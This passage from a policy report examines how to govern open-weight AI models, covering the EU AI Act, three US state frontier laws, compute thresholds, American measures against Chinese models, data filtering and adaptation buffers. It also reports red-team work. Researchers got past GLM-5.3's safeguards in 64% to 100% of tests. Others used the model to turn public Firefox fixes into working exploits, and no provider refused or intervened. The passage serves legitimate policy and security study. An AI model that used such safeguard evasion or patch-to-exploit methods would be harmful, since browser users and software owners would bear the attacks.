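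Developers of open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical documents, but still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. It also requires a free and open-source licence, and under the Commission's guidelines a licence that restricts users above a certain size does not qualify. Kimi K3 would probably fail both conditions. Its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training it took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

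The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the powers apply mainly to newer ones.

### What three American states require

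California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that follow a common template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three build on the safety frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily. They set a higher compute threshold than the EU and reserve the heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

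| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody may be about to die | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent |
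| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

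An amendment made New York's law much less strict. It cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures and replaced a test based on a developer's compute spending with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept its faster reporting deadline. It also gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

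The state fines are small for the companies the laws cover. At its early 2026 rate of $30 billion a year, Anthropic earned $1 million about every 18 minutes, whereas a 3% fine under the EU's rules would be $900 million. A state lawsuit could do more damage through publicity and the release of internal documents than through the fine. But in Illinois only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the law.

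Illinois's main addition is the yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied. This should make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and then ignore it. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor could confirm that it ran every test it had promised even if the tests were too easy. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing.

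All three laws focus on catastrophes. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the legislature considered before final passage defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A model that helps thousands of criminals commit small frauds could do a great deal of harm without meeting that definition.

### A test of the compute lines

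Epoch AI's May 2026 table of models gives compute estimates that make it possible to check which ones the lines would catch. The table below sets them beside each model's ECI score and shows how confident Epoch AI is in each compute figure:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 | No | No |
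| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had trained with about 86 times as much compute:

(5.0 × 10²⁶) ÷ (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 86.

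The scores for K2.5 (range 145.1 to 154.6) and Grok 4 (range 144.4 to 154.3) are too close to show which model is better. Yet the state laws would cover Grok 4 as a frontier model but not K2.5.

Methods improved in the six and a half months between the releases, which explains some of the difference in compute. At Epoch AI's central guess of a tenfold improvement a year, they would have improved about 3.6-fold, leaving a 24-fold difference. Distillation, wasteful training by xAI or a mistake in the speculative figure for Grok 4 could each explain part of that.

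The Chinese models' classification under the state laws is fairly certain. Epoch AI's figure for K2.5 would have to be too low by a factor of 17 for the model to cross those laws' 10²⁶ threshold. K2.5's position under the EU rules is less certain, because an underestimate by a factor of only 1.7 would put it over their 10²⁵ threshold.

More surprisingly, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, also appears to fall below the states' compute threshold, though California also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and other major changes, which could raise the total. OpenAI would still have to follow the law if any of its other models had crossed the threshold.

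Kimi K3 probably falls between the two compute thresholds. The estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only pre-training, but Moonshot's total would have to be about four times as high to reach 10²⁶. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or the later GLM-5.3. A regulator relying on a compute threshold would first have to ask Z.ai how much compute it used.

A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations might still escape the heaviest state duties if its annual revenue is below $500 million. Legislators chose the revenue test to spare start-ups, but it also exempts a small company with a very capable model. Moonshot's recurring revenue passed $100 million only in early 2026, so its 2025 revenue must have been far below the threshold. Alibaba would easily exceed it because the laws count the revenue of affiliated companies.

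### Whether to keep compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's non-profit research lab, predicted this problem in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, distillation and fine-tuning improve a model for little extra compute, and letting it work longer on each answer adds nothing to its training compute. She noted that Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. She concluded that governments' existing thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. If governments kept thresholds, she wanted them to adjust as the field changed, for instance by covering a fixed top percentage of models, and to form part of a broader index of risk.

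In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use of thresholds. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk, but pointed out that developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and a high threshold exempts nearly all small developers. They therefore recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely, and other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs.

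Their argument is strongest for the largest closed developers, whose new models will usually use far more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But a threshold is only useful if it rarely misses the models it is meant to catch, and a fixed threshold misses more each year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and methods improve tenfold a year, another developer could reach it with 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold also catches more models that are no longer remarkable. The EU can add models below its threshold, which partly solves this. Under California's law, a state agency is supposed to recommend updates each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

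Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate large developers instead of individual models, using a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research. This would cover small models distilled from large ones and models that a company uses internally but never releases. The approach fits OpenAI and Google well, but would do little about Moonshot or Z.ai, which build highly capable models on much smaller budgets.

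Rules could also depend on what a model can do in tests, which is closer to what regulators care about. However, regulators can't test a model before it exists, and testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. Anyone with enough chips can test an open-weight model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then the weights are public. A regulator that wants to act in time needs an earlier signal, and compute is still one of the few available. China's draft export catalogue uses compute alongside size and ability.

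### Developers outside the jurisdiction

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Moonshot would therefore need one for K3. If Moonshot refused, the Commission could fine it and order K3 off the European market, and European companies offering the model would have a strong reason to obey. But the Commission would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no European assets.

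A developer might try to avoid the Act by declaring that nobody may use its model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product and sells it takes over the developer's duties. Regulators can then enforce the rules against that company, though it may know too little about the model's training to produce the required documents.

New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Pozza and colleagues. A copy of a Chinese model on a server in Manhattan could therefore be covered, but only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the duties would still fall mainly on its developer. The attorney general could sue in New York and win by default if the developer never appeared. To collect, the state would have to find the developer's money in the United States. Moonshot's revenue-sharing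 agreements could make that easier, because the state could try to claim what American clouds owe the company, but a developer that gives its model away under a standard free licence has no such income.

Chip controls can reach a developer with no presence in the United States because they work through its suppliers. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right bottlenecks. But withholding chips is a blunt way to enforce a safety norm, because it slows careful developers as much as careless ones and doesn't make either publish a safety framework or report an accident. The US government could offer licences to developers that accept safety tests, but its January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China mainly concern the number of chips, their performance and who uses them.

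The Chinese government has the most direct power over a company like Moonshot, since it can inspect its offices, punish its managers and stop a release. American and European regulators who want Moonshot to report an incident within 72 hours would need Beijing to require it, or would have to make access to chips and customers valuable enough for Moonshot to agree.

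## Enforcing norms after weights are released

Once Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, even the Chinese government could not have recalled them. Nobody has a list of who holds copies, and a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer. According to AISI, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Governments and courts can still act against people who use the model. They can find and fine a company that sells access to K3, and they can prosecute someone who uses K3 to rob a bank under the same laws as any other robber. These methods work well against businesses but badly against users whom nobody can identify, so whether they are enough depends largely on how much damage one such user can do.

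### Licences and takedowns

Moonshot can see which cloud providers offer K3, and can sue one that refuses to sign the separate agreement the K3 licence requires. It is much less likely to catch someone who breaks the licence in private. As tianpan.co (2026) points out, the software that loads a model does not check whether the user has followed the licence.

Meta's terms for Llama banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had turned an early Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. Some capable models are released with almost no conditions on their use. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

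Websites can also remove files. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, but people kept sharing the file directly between computers. Hugging Face has also removed models on its own judgment. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained on posts from an abusive forum. Removal makes a model harder for a casual user to find, but does little to stop someone who already has it or knows where else to look.

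### Liability and criminal law

Most people who use a model as large as K3 rent access to it. The company that hosts the model can check its customers, look for signs of an attack and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Claude. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to enforce norms. This is much less true of small models, which people can run at home.

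Courts can already hold businesses responsible for what they do with open models. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude pictures of real people, a business that relies heavily on modified open-source image generators. By mid-2025 one operator had agreed to pay $100,000, and ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. The lawsuit did not require recalling any model weights, but similar sites are cheap to set up and their owners can be hard to find.

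A business that builds on an open model for ordinary purposes has to decide who will bear the risk. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that many laws do not yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones, and that a hosting company may offer contractual protections and security controls. A business that runs the weights itself usually gets no such protection, because standard free licences disclaim responsibility for anything that goes wrong.

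Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model, or any other large piece of software, is secure, so the order might have effectively banned commercial hosting. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be easier to meet and would still give hosts a reason to watch for attacks.

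Criminal law applies whatever model a person uses. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, to make sexual images of children. A judge later dismissed one charge, which concerned private possession, but let the others proceed. In that case, the police had a suspect to arrest. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker behind a wave of attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026 reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Bank hacking is illegal in all the relevant countries, but a prosecutor has to identify the attacker and find a country willing to make the arrest.

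### American measures against Chinese models

The US government has gone furthest in restricting the AI it buys and uses itself. In January 2025 the Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek's website after some Pentagon staff used it. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricted contractors' use of it.

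A copy of DeepSeek's model on a Pentagon server would not send data to China the way the website does. The House committee worries instead that the behaviour and security of downloaded models can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. This is a reasonable basis for caution in a weapons system, but a weaker one for a delivery company that uses a Chinese model to sort customer complaints.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that would extend the procurement bans. Reuters reported a separate plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. By late 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

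| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026 | Removes DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | In force |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Bars the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, or models derived from them | Not yet law |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars all federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
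| More Chinese companies on the Entity List | Restricts American exports to them | An official panel approved over 100 companies, but the White House held off |
| Host-liability order | Makes hosts guarantee security and pay for breaches | Considered in 2025, not issued |
| Disclosure rule | Makes companies name the Chinese models they use on their websites | Under discussion in November |

According to Reuters, as of 18 November 2026 the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its open models. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

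Procurement rules affect more than the government because federal contractors also sell to other customers. A software company may prefer to remove Qwen from its product entirely rather than maintain a separate version for the Pentagon. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committee also wants to keep Chinese models out of sensitive infrastructure and have suppliers list the AI components in their products.

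It will be hard to tell which products a ban covers. The Senate bill's definition of a derivative includes models made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a listed one. BTL-3, the coding model that adds a small set of weights to Qwen, is easy to classify because its makers disclose how it was built. It is harder to classify an American model trained partly on text that Qwen generated, and its developer may not know where all the text came from. The government would mostly have to trust suppliers' statements and punish the false ones it discovered.

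The disclosure plan relies on companies being embarrassed to reveal which models they use. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, but told Reuters that it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses Chinese ones only through approved American providers. A notice on its website disclosing its use of Qwen might lead some customers to complain, but others may not care, particularly if the service works.

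### The Entity List and the obstacles to a download ban

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on it, and the department will probably refuse to grant one (Malay Mail, 2026). In June 2026 a panel of officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some additions seemed certain, but there had been none by mid-October.

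The example of Z.ai suggests that listing a laboratory does not cut off American access to its models, though a source told Axios that it effectively would. The House committee notes that Z.ai is already on the list, yet it released GLM-5.3 worldwide in August 2026. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a free file sends the company almost nothing. Listing may still discourage cautious businesses, and it can stop American engineers from giving a Chinese developer technical help.

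A ban on the downloads themselves would need a different law. Presidents usually restrict foreign products under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that act exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. No court has settled whether the exemption covers model weights. Congress could pass a new law like the 2024 TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld. But people who publish and study weights would have their own free-speech argument, and judges might treat weights differently because, unlike TikTok, they don't collect Americans' data.

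The TikTok law also shows how a ban would probably work. It threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines and left individual users alone. Washington could similarly order Hugging Face to remove Qwen and American clouds to stop serving it. Law-abiding companies would obey, but anyone else could download the model from a foreign site such as Alibaba's ModelScope or copy the file from a friend's hard drive.

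American officials acknowledge that they cannot realistically remove or block models that people have downloaded and run themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. The House committee describes how companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Inspectors would have to find these private versions as well as the public ones on Hugging Face.

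The administration has so far avoided this problem. Its testing framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and officials are negotiating about access to Chinese models separately.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Regulators can do little about a model once its weights are released, so developers have looked for safeguards that stay in the model. People who have the weights can often remove safeguards that the developer added after the initial training. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it.

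O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, a filter first picked out documents with suspicious terms, and a small classifier then judged which of those documents contained knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

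The filtered models did far worse than unfiltered models on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on everything else. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards of other kinds.

That is a promising result, but the models were small. Training one took roughly

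6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

about a thousandth of the estimate for Kimi K3. A larger model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody put it in front of them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

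Later tests have been mixed. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model knew beyond chance, with no significant loss of useful ability. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined models of genetic sequences in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had filtered out.

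Hacking ability is harder to filter out than dangerous biology knowledge, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs in ordinary software has learned most of what it needs to find bugs for an attacker. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would also make the model worse at fixing software. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws by having it practise security tasks in a controlled environment, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer could skip this training, but it would lose customers who want the model for defence.

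### Using the lag to prepare

If dangerous abilities are going to spread anyway, governments and companies can use the time before they do to adapt. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to people who wanted to indefinitely prevent misusable models from spreading.

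Toner's argument depends on what a policy is trying to limit. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced models can watch the largest computing clusters. A government worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has a much harder job because that ability gets cheaper to develop every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, so that inspectors who began by watching a few enrichment plants would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land.

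She would therefore use the buffer to build defences. Power grid operators could overhaul their security, software companies could build the newest models into their defensive tools, and governments could plan how to recover from a large attack. She also supports lengthening the buffer by temporarily delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

Claude Mythos Preview was a good test of restricting a model to defenders. From April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, under Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches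 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to better methods of directing the models as well as to better models.

Defenders had a buffer of only about 143 days, less than five months, between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Warning defenders earlier could have added up to six weeks, the time Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement.

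Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks. GLM-5.3's six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch AI's hacking benchmarks suggests that it was slightly weaker. Either way, a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years cannot change much in seven months.

### The Firefox experiment

Defenders cannot finish all their work during the buffer, because programmers keep finding and fixing flaws. In an open-source program such as Firefox, anyone can read a fix before users receive it. In the time between, called the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to learn about a flaw that most people's browsers still have.

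In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. In a realistic offline set-up, they gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each version, using only information available when that version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a prepared web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours.

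The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments and preparation, or at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. A criminal would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once, and could then attack each new version for about $1,000.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team also spent around $100,000 on them. The team did not take this as strong evidence that Chrome was safe from better prompts or stronger models, and early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, due for release within days, might be better at this kind of work. The successful attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder.

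This is a serious problem for anyone relying on adaptation buffers alone. Months of early access to Mythos helped Mozilla find old flaws, but each new fix starts another race that lasts days. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. A browser maker can do that, but it will be much harder for the maker of a hospital scanner that needs a technician's visit for every update.

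The researchers ran the experiment using GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and none of them refused or intervened. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Providers could monitor for this kind of work, but they would sometimes block legitimate security researchers, and an attacker with enough chips could run the model without them.

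### When to withhold a model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The paper reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not measured this. For example, a study might show that a model can help write a convincing scam email, but not whether scammers needed the help. The evidence of added harm was clearer for fake sexual images.

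Their test has six parts, which can be applied to GLM-5.3 and the Firefox attacks:

| Part of the test | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | An attacker with little skill steals files and passwords from people who visit a web page |
| How large is the risk without the open model? | Skilled attackers could already exploit the patch gap, but needed much more time or access to a restricted model |
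| What defences exist? | Automatic updates, now weekly |
| What is the evidence of added risk? | Successful attacks on all six Firefox versions, but none on Chrome |
| How easily can people defend themselves? | Fairly easily for browsers, with faster updates; much less easily for equipment that rarely gets them |
| What remains uncertain? | The cost to a real criminal, and how much the same model helps defenders |

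The experiment had no comparison group of attackers using older models or no AI, so it does not measure the marginal risk exactly. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. Still, their results are much better evidence of marginal risk than Kapoor and colleagues had for hacking in 2024.

Other evidence supports releasing many models. Before K3's weights came out, British and American government testers found that it performed significantly below other frontier models in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI ran a tougher test on gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. Withholding either model would have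 deprived many ordinary users of it and prevented little harm.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only makes some people get it elsewhere. Restricting access to Mythos Preview did control the ability for a few months, and defenders used that time well. The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when it is the first with a dangerous ability, and weakens once somebody else publishes a similar one. But by the same reasoning, each release makes the next one look harmless, and the total risk can grow a lot without any single developer failing the test.

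GLM-5.3 had some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that conclusion, but the Epoch AI team's experience with unhindered access also supports it.

Some proposals fall between free release and permanent secrecy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests tying the degree of openness to a risk assessment, so that a developer might give a risky model to vetted researchers first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and has called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. His critics worry that such tests would mainly protect the largest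 companies from competition. Whether they would depends heavily on the capability threshold and on who runs the tests.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed a similar plan, but two weeks is very little time for defenders to prepare.
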